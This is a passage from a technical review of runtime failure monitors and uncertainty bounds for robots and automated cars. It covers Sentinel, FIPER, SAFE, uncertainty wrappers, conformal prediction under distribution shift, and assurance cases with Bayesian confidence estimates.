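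Unfamiliarity can be a poor predictor of failure. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested two simulated robots that together close a box. When the box had an unfamiliar size or shape, they still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors based on distance in a feature space flagged every run on these boxes, so their alarms did not distinguish failures from successes. For this reason, several recent monitors try to predict task failure directly.

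### Inconsistent plans and stalled tasks

Many robot policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel, the monitor Agia developed with colleagues, checks whether the overlapping parts match. A robot whose plans keep switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right is likely to hit it.

Comparing one plan with the next would cause false alarms, because a policy with two good options may pick either. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of plans at each step and computes a statistical distance D between successive batches, using only the actions that overlap. It adds these distances up over the run:

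η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. Agia used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. The method needs no examples of failure.

A robot that stops moving, or confidently puts an object in the wrong place, still has consistent plans. To catch such failures, Sentinel gives a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model classifies the run as fine or failing. Sentinel raises an alarm if either the model or the consistency check flags a failure.

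In the box-closing simulation, the consistency check alone caught 99% of failures and flagged 6% of successes. On the unfamiliar boxes, it flagged only 7% of successes, while the feature-distance detectors flagged all of them. But in tests where the robots mostly stalled or drifted off course, it caught 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7%.

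Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushes a chair under a table. Sentinel caught all 10 failures, on average 9.6 seconds into the run, and wrongly flagged one of 10 successes. This is encouraging, but a monitor that misses a quarter of failures would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time.

The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond, during which a car at 45 mph would travel about 280 metres. Newer models may be faster, and Agia argues that a stalled task does not need an urgent response. That is reasonable for a robot pushing a chair, but less so for a car stalled on a level crossing. Agia also states that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and is not designed to predict them.

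### Requiring two warning signs

A running total of the distances can only grow, and failed runs tend to last longest because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. A high total may therefore partly reflect the length of the run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) found that running totals could improve accuracy but delayed the alarm considerably. The paper's own monitor, FIPER, uses only a window of recent steps.

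FIPER computes one score from what the robot observes and another from what it plans to do. For the first score, a network with fixed random weights turns the features of each camera image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns from successful runs to reproduce those numbers. The two networks' outputs differ more on images unlike those from the successful runs, so the difference measures how unfamiliar an image is.

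The second score is the entropy of a batch of sampled plans. Entropy rises when the plans scatter and stays fairly low when they form two tight groups. Variance would be misleading, because it is also large when the plans split between two good options.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds. An unfamiliar scene does not trigger it if the policy's plans remain clear, and neither does brief uncertainty in a familiar scene. Römer and colleagues compared FIPER with four other methods on five tasks, changing the shapes, sizes or positions of objects to cause failures. One of the four was Sentinel's consistency check, and the other three measured how unfamiliar the observations or actions were.

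| Task | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average alarm, as share of time limit | FIPER's balanced accuracy | Best rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 75% | 43% | 32% | 66% | 67% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 84% | 38% | 28% | 73% | 75% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 98% | 56% | 32% | 71% | 71% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 100% | 30% | 33% | 85% | 67% |
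| Pushing a chair (real) | 100% | 7% | 27% | 96% | 92% |

On average, FIPER caught 92% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. Its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for the best rival. Its lead came from the two real tasks, which had 20 test runs each. It did not beat the best rival on any of the simulated tasks, which had 300 to 800 runs each. FIPER's main advantage is that it works tolerably on every task, whereas the method that did best at stacking blocks flagged every run of the chair task. The figures probably somewhat overstate the performance of all the methods, because the researchers chose each one's window length and type of threshold according to its results on these same tasks.

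Requiring both warning signs made a large difference. When either score could trigger the alarm, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes. This version could still make sense where a failure might injure someone and a false alarm causes a delay of only a few seconds.

The threshold involves a similar choice. A stricter threshold reduced the share of successes that were flagged from 35% to 16%, but it caught only 72% of failures, and the average alarm came at 47% of the time limit instead of 30%. Whether that is too late depends on how quickly a fallback can act. False alarms would make up a much larger share of alarms in ordinary use, where failures are rarer than in these tests.

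The stricter threshold comes with a formal limit on the false alarm rate. The limit averaged 5.5% across the settings tested, but the actual rate was about three times as high. Römer and colleagues explain that the limit holds only for runs under familiar conditions, while most of their test runs had altered objects or starting positions. The limit therefore does not apply under unfamiliar conditions, where engineers most want a monitor.

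### Reading the policy's internal state

Sentinel and FIPER learn what success looks like for one task at a time. This is a problem for vision-language-action models, general-purpose policies that take camera images and a written instruction, because people will give them instructions nobody has tested. *SAFE* (2025) introduces a monitor, also called SAFE, that trains on many tasks and must then work on new ones.

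SAFE feeds the activations from the policy's last layer to a small network with one or two layers. Unlike the other two monitors, it learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. Each training run needs only a label for its outcome, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong. The idea came from plotting these activations for a policy called π0-FAST. When the policy was failing, they clustered in the same region across different tasks.

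The main test in *SAFE* used simulated household and tabletop tasks, some of them held out of training. In one benchmark, failed runs always last until the time limit, so a monitor that only counted seconds would have scored perfectly. *SAFE* avoids this by comparing all runs of a task at the same length.

ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. On unseen tasks, SAFE averaged a ROC-AUC of 78%, and the best of 17 alternatives, a distance in the policy's feature space, reached 74%. The entropy of the policy's output reached only 54% to 58%, which fits Keller and colleagues' finding that such entropy is almost uncorrelated with failure.

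SAFE also runs fast enough for real-time control, adding less than a millisecond per decision. Some competing methods sample ten plans instead of one, which made the policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

The results on a real robot arm were much weaker. With 13 tasks and 60 runs of each, no method exceeded 64% on the unseen tasks. Successful and failed runs were no longer clearly separate in plots of the policy's features, perhaps because real failures were more varied, as *SAFE* suggests. In the real failures it illustrates, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, although in simulation some alarms may have come before the failure.

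False alarms were also hard to control. The researchers set the thresholds on familiar tasks and then applied them to unfamiliar ones. In three of the five settings, SAFE flagged more successful runs than the chosen limit allowed, and the alternatives had the same problem.

### Practising on changed conditions

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prepare the monitor for such changes. They alter the scene or the instruction, for example by adding a soft toy near the target or by changing "pick up the cube" to "grab the cube". They then run the policy again and use the new runs to train SAFE's small network and set its threshold, leaving the policy unchanged.

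They tested the result under larger changes, including new objects, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The maximum is 1, and each score is an average over nine threshold settings.

| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|
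| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four cases, but for π0 on the real robot, both had F1 scores well below that of a rule that flags every run. That rule would be useless in practice, since the robot would never finish a task. It scores high because more than half of the real runs failed and F1 does not count successful runs that are correctly left unflagged. Even so, a score of 0.54 means that the monitor missed many failures, raised many false alarms, or both.

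Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a ROC-AUC of 0.38 for SAFECAST in this setting, compared with 0.26 for SAFE. These figures come from only nine threshold settings, so they are not comparable with the 78% above. Flagging every run scores 0 on this version of the measure, instead of the usual 0.5.

Collecting altered runs on a real robot is slow. The real-robot training set for π0 had only 44 ordinary runs and 32 altered ones. Training the small network in simulation and using real runs only to set the threshold worked better than using real runs for both.

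Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal limit on false alarms, and that the monitor may still do badly when a change is unlike any it was trained on. Engineers can add clutter and reword instructions in training because they expect these changes, but they cannot include a change that nobody has thought of, which Gansch and Adee would call ontological uncertainty.

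## Error bounds calibrated on held-out data

To find out how often a network is wrong at a given uncertainty score, such as an entropy of 0.41 bits or a feature distance of 5, engineers can run it on held-out data (labelled examples not used for training) and count the errors. They can then turn the count into a guarantee. An uncertainty wrapper gives an upper bound on the chance that a classification is wrong, and conformal prediction gives a range around a prediction that contains the true value with a chosen frequency.

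### Sorting situations by how hard they are

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, developed the uncertainty wrapper. It treats the network as a black box and uses circumstances such as rain, darkness or distance to estimate the chance of an error. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how it works.

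Engineers first choose the quality factors that matter and a way to measure each one, such as a rain sensor or a small network that recognises rain. A learning algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of questions about these factors that sorts situations into groups with similar error rates. One group, or leaf, might contain pedestrians more than 15 metres away in heavy rain. Engineers then run fresh data through the tree, count the errors in each leaf and calculate an upper bound on its error rate. The fresh data must represent the conditions in which the car will drive.

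The upper bound is needed because a leaf with no observed errors can still have a positive error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 independent samples is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If a decision-tree leaf contains 1,000 held-out samples and no errors, engineers can state with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 0.3%. With n error-free samples, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that errors are rarer than one in a million would take about 3 million error-free samples in that leaf alone. Splitting a leaf creates more specific groups, but each has fewer samples and therefore a looser bound.

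During operation, the car measures the quality factors, follows the tree to a leaf and looks up the bound. This takes little computing, and an expert can read the tree and check whether it makes sense. However, the bound can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrians. Averaging many trees was the most promising, but the result was harder to interpret and took more computing.

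A separate check estimates the chance that the car is outside its intended scope. It might compare the car's GPS position with a map of Germany, or measure how similar the current input is to the development data. Suppose the leaf's error bound is 0.3% and the chance that the car has left its scope is 2%. If any output outside the scope may be wrong, the overall bound is about 2.3%.

Both parts depend on factors that engineers thought to include. In the IIHS tests, two cars failed to slow for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs. A wrapper whose decision tree did not split on clothing would have given that dummy the same error bound as one dressed in black, and a scope check based on location and weather would not have flagged the scene.

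### Combining several images of the same sign

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues extended the wrapper to sequences of images. They used 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached a German traffic sign. Software added nine kinds of defect, including rain, darkness and dirt on the lens, in combinations based on historical weather data. They calibrated the wrapper on 392 series and tested it on another 392, using 28 altered versions of each. Every leaf contained at least 200 samples, and the bounds had 99.9% confidence.

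The network misread 7.9% of single images. Taking a majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. The wrapper then estimated how likely the vote was to be wrong.

Multiplying the individual chances of error would be badly misleading because the errors, like those of networks in an ensemble, are not independent. Dirt on the lens, for example, affects every image in a series. Groß and colleagues instead gave the decision tree extra factors, such as the share of earlier images that agree with the vote.

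They compared the estimates using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated chance of error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. An estimate of 10% scores 0.01 if the output is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Always estimating 5.6%, the vote's overall error rate, would score 0.0526. In the table, overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from understating the error rate.

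| Output | How the chance of error was estimated | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote | Ordinary wrapper on the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Vote | Product of all the estimates so far | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Highest estimate so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Lowest estimate so far | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Vote | Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

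About half of the improvement from 0.0661 to 0.0356 came from the vote making fewer errors, and the rest from better estimates. The product had a respectable Brier score even though it was by far the most overconfident estimate, so engineers should not choose an estimate for a safety system by Brier score alone.

In 65.9% of cases, the time-series wrapper gave its lowest bound, an error rate of at most 0.72%. That bound is useful for a network that misreads one image in 13, but it still allows about seven errors in 1,000.

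The bound may also be too optimistic, because the standard calculation assumes independent samples. Each series has ten images and 28 versions, so a single physical sign could supply 280 samples, more than the minimum for a leaf. A leaf filled this way would contain much less evidence than one with the same number of independent samples.

Groß and colleagues did not build a scope check, because all their data came from within the intended scope. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), which applies the wrapper to networks that classify blood cells, omits the check for the same reason. Neither study therefore tested the part of the wrapper meant to deal with unfamiliar conditions.

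### Putting a range around a prediction

For a quantity such as distance, split conformal prediction is a better fit. "Split" refers to dividing the data into one part for training and another for calibration. Engineers run the trained network on K calibration cases, record the size of each error and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If they want the range to miss the truth at most a fraction δ of the time, they set its half-width to the pth smallest error, where

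p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration errors and a 10% miss rate, p = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest error sets the range. If that error is 5 metres and the network predicts that a pedestrian is 33 metres away, the range runs from 28 to 38 metres.

The rule works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked together with the 99 calibration errors. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This argument does not depend on the network's accuracy or the distribution of its errors, although a poor network gets a wide range.

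If p is larger than K, no calibration error is large enough to set the range, so the range is infinite. A finite range therefore requires at least nine calibration errors for a 10% miss rate and at least 999 for a 0.1% miss rate.

The basic method gives every prediction a range of the same width. Engineers can make the range wider in harder scenes by dividing each calibration error by the network's predicted standard deviation, then multiplying the bound on these scaled errors by the standard deviation predicted for the new scene. When the network predicts a class, conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a range, and a robot can ask a person for help when the set contains more than one label.

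The guarantee holds on average across situations, so the range can still miss the true value far too often at night. Good overall calibration has the same limitation. Calibrating separately for day and night would fix this problem, but engineers cannot do the same for every combination of conditions.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 99 errors in the calibration set and a target miss rate of 10%, the true miss rate for any one set typically differs from the target by about three percentage points. Unlike the basic conformal guarantee, the wrapper's confidence level accounts for the chance of collecting an unrepresentative calibration set.

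Both averages assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent cases from the same conditions are exchangeable, but consecutive frames from one drive usually are not, because fog may thicken or the car may leave a city for a motorway. One solution is to treat a whole drive as a single case and record its largest error, after scaling the errors so that distant predictions do not dominate. Calibration with 99 errors then requires 99 drives. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for predictions of how other road users will move.

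### Warning test pilots

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to warn pilots when to abort a manoeuvre. Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to learn an aircraft's dynamics, which aren't known exactly beforehand. The researchers simulated many versions of an aircraft, drawing the parameters at random from a known range. In each run, the pilot pushed the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A run was unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g.

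The researchers repeated the simulation until they had 50 unsafe runs, and kept the safe runs as well. Their monitor uses the last three readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart, to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second later. It then computes

score = (distance to the nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to the nearest safe example)²

A low score indicates danger. The threshold comes from the scores of the 50 unsafe examples, each measured against the others. For a 10% miss rate, the monitor raises an alarm when the score is at or below the 46th smallest of the 50. The lowest miss rate that 50 examples can support is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

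Calibrating on unsafe runs limits the share of dangerous flights that the monitor misses. Sentinel and FIPER set their thresholds using successful runs, which limits false alarms instead. A limit on missed dangers is the more useful guarantee for a test pilot, but it requires examples of failure, which are much easier to collect in a simulator than in the air.

Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with 10 different datasets and tested the monitor on 500 runs. Its miss rate stayed below every target they tried, and it raised no alarm on most safe runs across a wide range of targets. It did better than versions that skipped the prediction step. The only alternative it did not beat applied conformal prediction directly to the predicted sideways acceleration. This is expected when engineers can write down the safety rule. The nearest-neighbour score is meant for cases where they can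 judge safety only afterwards, for example through a slow structural analysis.

A quarter-second warning would leave a pilot almost no time to act, because a person takes about that long to react to a simple signal. The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft is one more random draw from the simulated range. The test runs were such draws, so exchangeability held by design. Flight tests are meant to discover whether a real aircraft behaves differently near its limits, and such a difference could break the guarantee.

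### When conditions differ from the calibration data

In unforeseen conditions, the guarantee no longer applies because the new error is not equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose a car's distance errors follow a bell curve and its range misses the true distance 10% of the time. If snow doubles the errors, the same range misses 41% of the time. The range's width depends only on the old errors, so it stays the same, and the car has no warning that the range is now too narrow.

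A bound can still be useful outside the conditions used to calibrate it. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a controller to set the throttle of a simulated F-16. They wrote the controller's requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. In the hardest test, the aircraft had to stay within 2% of the commanded airspeed throughout the last five seconds of a run.

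Beirami and Islam's conformal shield predicts the next airspeed for each possible throttle setting, puts a conformal range around the prediction, and looks for a setting that meets the requirement even at the worst point in that range. A simpler shield only limits how fast the throttle can change. They calibrated the range in normal conditions, then added disturbances such as sensor noise, delays and a different aerodynamic model while tightening the requirement. Each table entry shows how often the controller met the requirement in 20 runs.

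| Conditions | No shield | Simple shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild stress | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate stress | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong stress | 60% | 75% | 95% |

Under strong stress, the conformal shield succeeded in 19 runs, the simple shield in 15 and the unshielded controller in 12. With so few runs, the difference between the two shields could be due to chance. The simulation was also greatly simplified, since airspeed and engine power were the only parts of the aircraft's state that changed.

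The statistics do not support Beirami and Islam's claim of a strong probabilistic guarantee under changed conditions. They calibrated the range in normal conditions, and even there they allowed each one-step prediction to miss 30% of the time. The shield probably succeeded because looking ahead and choosing a throttle setting with some margin helps even when the range is too narrow.

### Adjusting the range after each miss

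Adaptive conformal prediction changes the range as errors come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate δ in the quantile rule with a working value δₜ, which the software updates after each prediction:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and their step size of 0.005, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each success raises δₜ by 0.0005, which narrows the next range. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, so δₜ stays steady on average when the range misses 10% of the time.

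The long-run guarantee holds however conditions change. If δₜ starts at 0.1, the average miss rate after T predictions is within about 181/T of the target. The rate could still be as high as 28% after 1,000 predictions, but is at most about 12% after 10,000. At ten predictions a second, 10,000 predictions take about 17 minutes.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily share prices. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed range failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive range's miss rate stayed close to 10% when averaged over two-year windows. A trader may be able to accept some bad days if the average is reliable, but accurate predictions later cannot undo a car's collision with a pedestrian.

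In the worst case, every range misses after a sudden change until δₜ falls below zero and the range becomes infinite. This takes 23 misses in a row, or 2.3 seconds at ten predictions a second. A car at 45 mph would travel about 46 metres in that time, well over the 29 metres it needs to stop. A larger step size speeds up the response but makes the range fluctuate more.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that keeps the miss rate close to the target over shorter periods as well as in the long run. The guarantee applies to the average over a period, not to the next prediction. Even useless ranges can meet a long-run target. For example, software that gave an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would miss exactly 10% of the time. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much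 extra prediction error a long-run requirement can cause.

The update also requires the true answer. A share price is known the next day, and a car can check an earlier distance estimate as it gets closer, but it may never get the true answer for a pedestrian it failed to detect. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) studies a filter that uses a learned function to score how safe each action is and overrides unsafe ones. Since the true safety of an action is unknown, the method compares the score with an updated one computed after the next observation. The guarantee therefore covers how well the learned function predicts its own later output.

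Huriot and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that used camera images to drive to goals while avoiding obstacles, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps. With a fixed threshold, the car spent 140 steps per run in states that the learned function rated unsafe, compared with 20 for an adaptive threshold with a 10% target. These counts depend on the function's ratings, so they don't measure collisions. The car reached 1.2 goals per run with the fixed threshold, 0.8 with the adaptive one and 5.9 with no filter. Huriot and colleagues describe the safety guarantee as "soft".

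### Widening the range in advance

Engineers can instead widen the range beforehand to allow for a shift of limited size. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *Robust Validation*. The simplest version measures the shift by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. If 5% of situations in operation are of a kind that never appeared in the calibration data and the rest are unchanged, the distance is 0.05.

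In the worst case, the range misses in all of those new situations. To keep the total miss rate at δ when the shift is at most ε, engineers therefore use the pth smallest error with

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

With 99 calibration errors, a 10% miss rate and a shift of up to 0.05, the 95th smallest error sets the range instead of the 90th. Unlike the adaptive guarantee, this guarantee applies from the first prediction. But if the shift could be 0.10, the rule would require the 100th smallest of 99 errors, so the range becomes infinite. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) shows that, with this measure of shift, no finite range works once the shift is as large as the allowed miss rate, however much calibration data there is.

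This is a severe limit for safety, because a range that may miss once in 1,000 cases can tolerate only a shift of less than 0.001. In Gansch and Adee's hypothetical example, 10% of the objects a camera encounters are of an unknown kind. If the calibration data contained none of them, even a 10% miss rate would require an infinite range.

For smaller shifts, the method works as intended. The 2023 paper predicted the altitude of a simulated F-16 after raising the noise from 3 to 3.5 feet, with an allowed miss rate of 20%. It estimated the shift at 0.142, so it widened the prediction range by setting it from the 1,885th smallest of 2,000 errors instead of the 1,601st. Over 50 repetitions, only the wider range met the target. In a second test, a simulated robot arm picked up a box whose possible starting positions had moved by one centimetre in each horizontal direction. The estimated shift was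 0.051, which would take up about half of an allowed miss rate of 10%.

To check their method, the researchers estimated the shift for the robot arm by comparing 800 runs from the old conditions with 800 from the new ones. They suggest that in practice engineers could treat the size of the shift as a tuning parameter. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to swarms of drones in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, and they acknowledge that the shift's exact size is often not known beforehand.

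Rahaman and colleagues reduce the need for guesswork by measuring a feature of the current conditions, such as traffic density. A generative model trained on data from varied conditions then produces artificial prediction errors to match the current ones. The range only has to cover the difference between the artificial errors and the real ones. In a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles, a planner that kept clear of these ranges was almost always safe in ten sets of conditions, five of them absent from the model's training data. The ranges also met their target of containing the obstacles' paths 90% of the time.

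However, most of the new conditions lay between conditions in the training data. When no data exist for a new situation, Rahaman and colleagues estimate the shift from the nearest situations they do have. This is reasonable for medium-density traffic if the data cover light and heavy traffic, but it does not help with a kind of road user missing from the data. They state that the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge.

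Engineers therefore have to justify the size of shift they assume with evidence from outside the calibration set. They might use records from a similar fleet to estimate how often new kinds of object appear, or exclude snow from the operational design domain and check that the car stays out of it. If they assume a shift of 0.05 and the true shift is 0.20, a range meant to miss 10% of the time could miss 25% of the time, and the conformal calculation would not reveal the mistake.

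## Uncertainty estimates built on a safety argument

If engineers assume that conditions will shift by no more than 5%, they set out their reasons in an assurance case, along with everything else that the car's safety depends on. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property. When that property is safety, it is also called a safety case. An assurance-based estimate measures how well the argument and its evidence support a claim in the case.

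Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with fixed rules. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes how a British committee found in the 1970s that prescribing specific safety measures encouraged companies to comply without thinking. Rules also took so long to write that they were often out of date when they took effect. Britain therefore required operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions, and the approach later spread to offshore oil, railways and defence.

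A small assurance case for emergency braking might start from the claim that the braking system keeps the car inside its safety envelope on dry city roads at up to 45 mph. Engineers could divide this into three claims, one for each stage of the sense-plan-act loop.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Perception detects any pedestrian in the car's path from at least 40 metres away | Error counts on held-out recordings | The recordings resemble the roads where the car will drive, and the lens is clean |
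| The planning software orders full braking before the gap shrinks to the stopping distance | A mathematical proof about the code | The distance it receives is accurate to within five metres |
| The brakes slow the car at 7 metres per second squared | Track tests and maintenance records | The road is dry |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these claims to the main one. In this example, the reasoning is that the car can leave its safety envelope only if at least one stage fails. In the Tempe crash, the planning software delayed braking by one second, so the second claim would have been false. An assurance case would have given reviewers a definite statement to check, although it would not have fixed the software.

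Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for goals, evidence and assumptions. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that the notation leaves much to expert judgement, including whether a goal needs all of its supporting claims or only one. Real cases are much larger than this one. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites a complete published case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that uses machine learning.

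### How the estimate differs from a statistical one

An assurance-based estimate concerns a safety claim, such as that the car will stop in time, whereas a statistical estimate usually concerns one output, such as whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian. A neural network could identify the pedestrian correctly, but the safety claim could still be false because the brakes are worn.

An assurance-based estimate can also draw on more varied inputs, including test results, proofs, maintenance records, reviews of how the developers worked and readings from run-time monitors. It can use statistical estimates as evidence too. For example, disagreement within an ensemble is relevant to the perception claim but not to the claim about the brakes.

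For unforeseen conditions, the most important difference between conformal ranges and assurance cases is how they treat assumptions. A conformal range relies on new cases resembling the calibration cases, and its width stays the same if they do not. An assurance case states this assumption explicitly, so engineers can question it, support it with evidence and sometimes monitor it while the car is driving. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) puts this condition in its main claim, which covers a system only "while operating within its defined scope".

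The disadvantage is that these estimates depend more on judgement than statistical methods do. Nobody has counted how often a proof about braking software leaves out something important, whereas engineers can count how often a network misses pedestrians. Statistical methods also involve judgement, for instance in choosing how large a shift to allow for, but engineers can check more of their results against outcomes. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), which computes assurance values during operation, objects that earlier methods are hard to validate because they rely on subjective data.

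### From a perception fault to a crash

Rueß and Burton call a component faulty if it does not meet its safety specification, and they call it a failure if the whole system acts unsafely. They connect the two with Bayes' rule:

P(Failure) × P(Faulty | Failure) = P(Failure | Faulty) × P(Faulty)

If only a perception fault can cause a failure, then P(Faulty | Failure) = 1, and the chance of a failure is P(Failure | Faulty) × P(Faulty).

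Suppose the network's own uncertainty estimate gives a 2% chance of a perception fault in the current situation, and one fault in ten leads to a failure. If every failure involves a perception fault, the chance of a failure is 0.2%. If only 80% of failures did, the chance would be 0.2% / 0.8, or 0.25%.

The 2% figure is valid only in conditions like those in which engineers validated the network. Suppose the evidence in the assurance case justifies only 90% confidence that the current conditions match, and that the chance of a fault is 50% if they do not. Then

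P(Faulty) = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

and the chance of a failure is 0.68%, more than three times the original figure.

Doubt about the conditions contributes 5 of the 6.8 percentage points. Cutting the network's fault rate in familiar conditions from 2% to 1% would lower the chance of a failure only to 0.59%. Raising confidence in the conditions from 90% to 99%, perhaps with a sensor that detects rain, would lower it to about 0.25%.

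The 50% is the least reliable number because it describes conditions that nobody has tested. The uncertainty wrapper avoids this guess by treating every output outside its scope as wrong, which would raise the chance of a fault in this example to 11.8%. Faults may also be more dangerous in unfamiliar conditions. If three in ten faults in those conditions led to a failure, instead of one in ten, the chance of a failure would be 1.68%.

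The 0.68% is also an average of two very different situations. The chance of a failure is 0.2% if the conditions match and 5% if they do not. The car is always in one situation or the other, so it is more useful to find out which one than to refine the average.

Rueß and Burton do not make clear whether "faulty" means that a component is wrong now or that it could ever be wrong. The calculation above uses the probability that it is wrong now. Under the second meaning, P(Faulty) would be 1 for a network that misreads one sign in 13, whatever its confidence about the current image, because that network certainly fails a specification that allows no errors.

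### Networks of probabilities

The 6.8% calculation is a very small Bayesian network, also called a Bayesian belief network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows showing which statements affect which others. Each statement has a table giving its probability for every combination of true and false among the statements that affect it. A Bayesian neural network is a different thing. The main advantage of a Bayesian network is that it can represent dependence. For example, fog could make both the camera and the laser sensor less reliable, so engineers would draw an arrow from fog to each.

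In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) work through a larger network for software that has passed its tests. The tests are only as reliable as the oracle, the program that decides whether each result is correct, and an error in the specification could affect both the software and the oracle. They assume a 99% chance that the specification is correct and, if it is, a 99% chance that the software is correct and a 95% chance that the oracle is.

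Bloomfield and Rushby report that incorrect software would pass the tests 33% of the time, but this cannot follow from their table. The table gives incorrect software a 5% chance of passing with a correct oracle and a 30% chance with a bad one, so the overall figure must lie between the two, and it works out to about 14%. They probably made a mistake entering the numbers, but their point that a poor oracle weakens the evidence from testing still holds. They also say they made up the probabilities to illustrate the method. Still, a reviewer could easily miss the mistake because 33% looks plausible.

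### Separating disbelief from missing evidence

A probability of 50% can mean that there is strong evidence for even odds or that there is no evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes the two cases by leaving some of the total weight uncommitted. Suppose an analysis of the brakes assigns a weight of 0.7 to the claim that they are safe and 0.1 to the claim that they are not, leaving 0.2 uncommitted. The belief that they are safe is then 0.7. The plausibility is 0.9, which is the highest value that further evidence could raise the belief to.

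Subjective logic uses the same three parts, called belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and links them to counts of evidence. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against it,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

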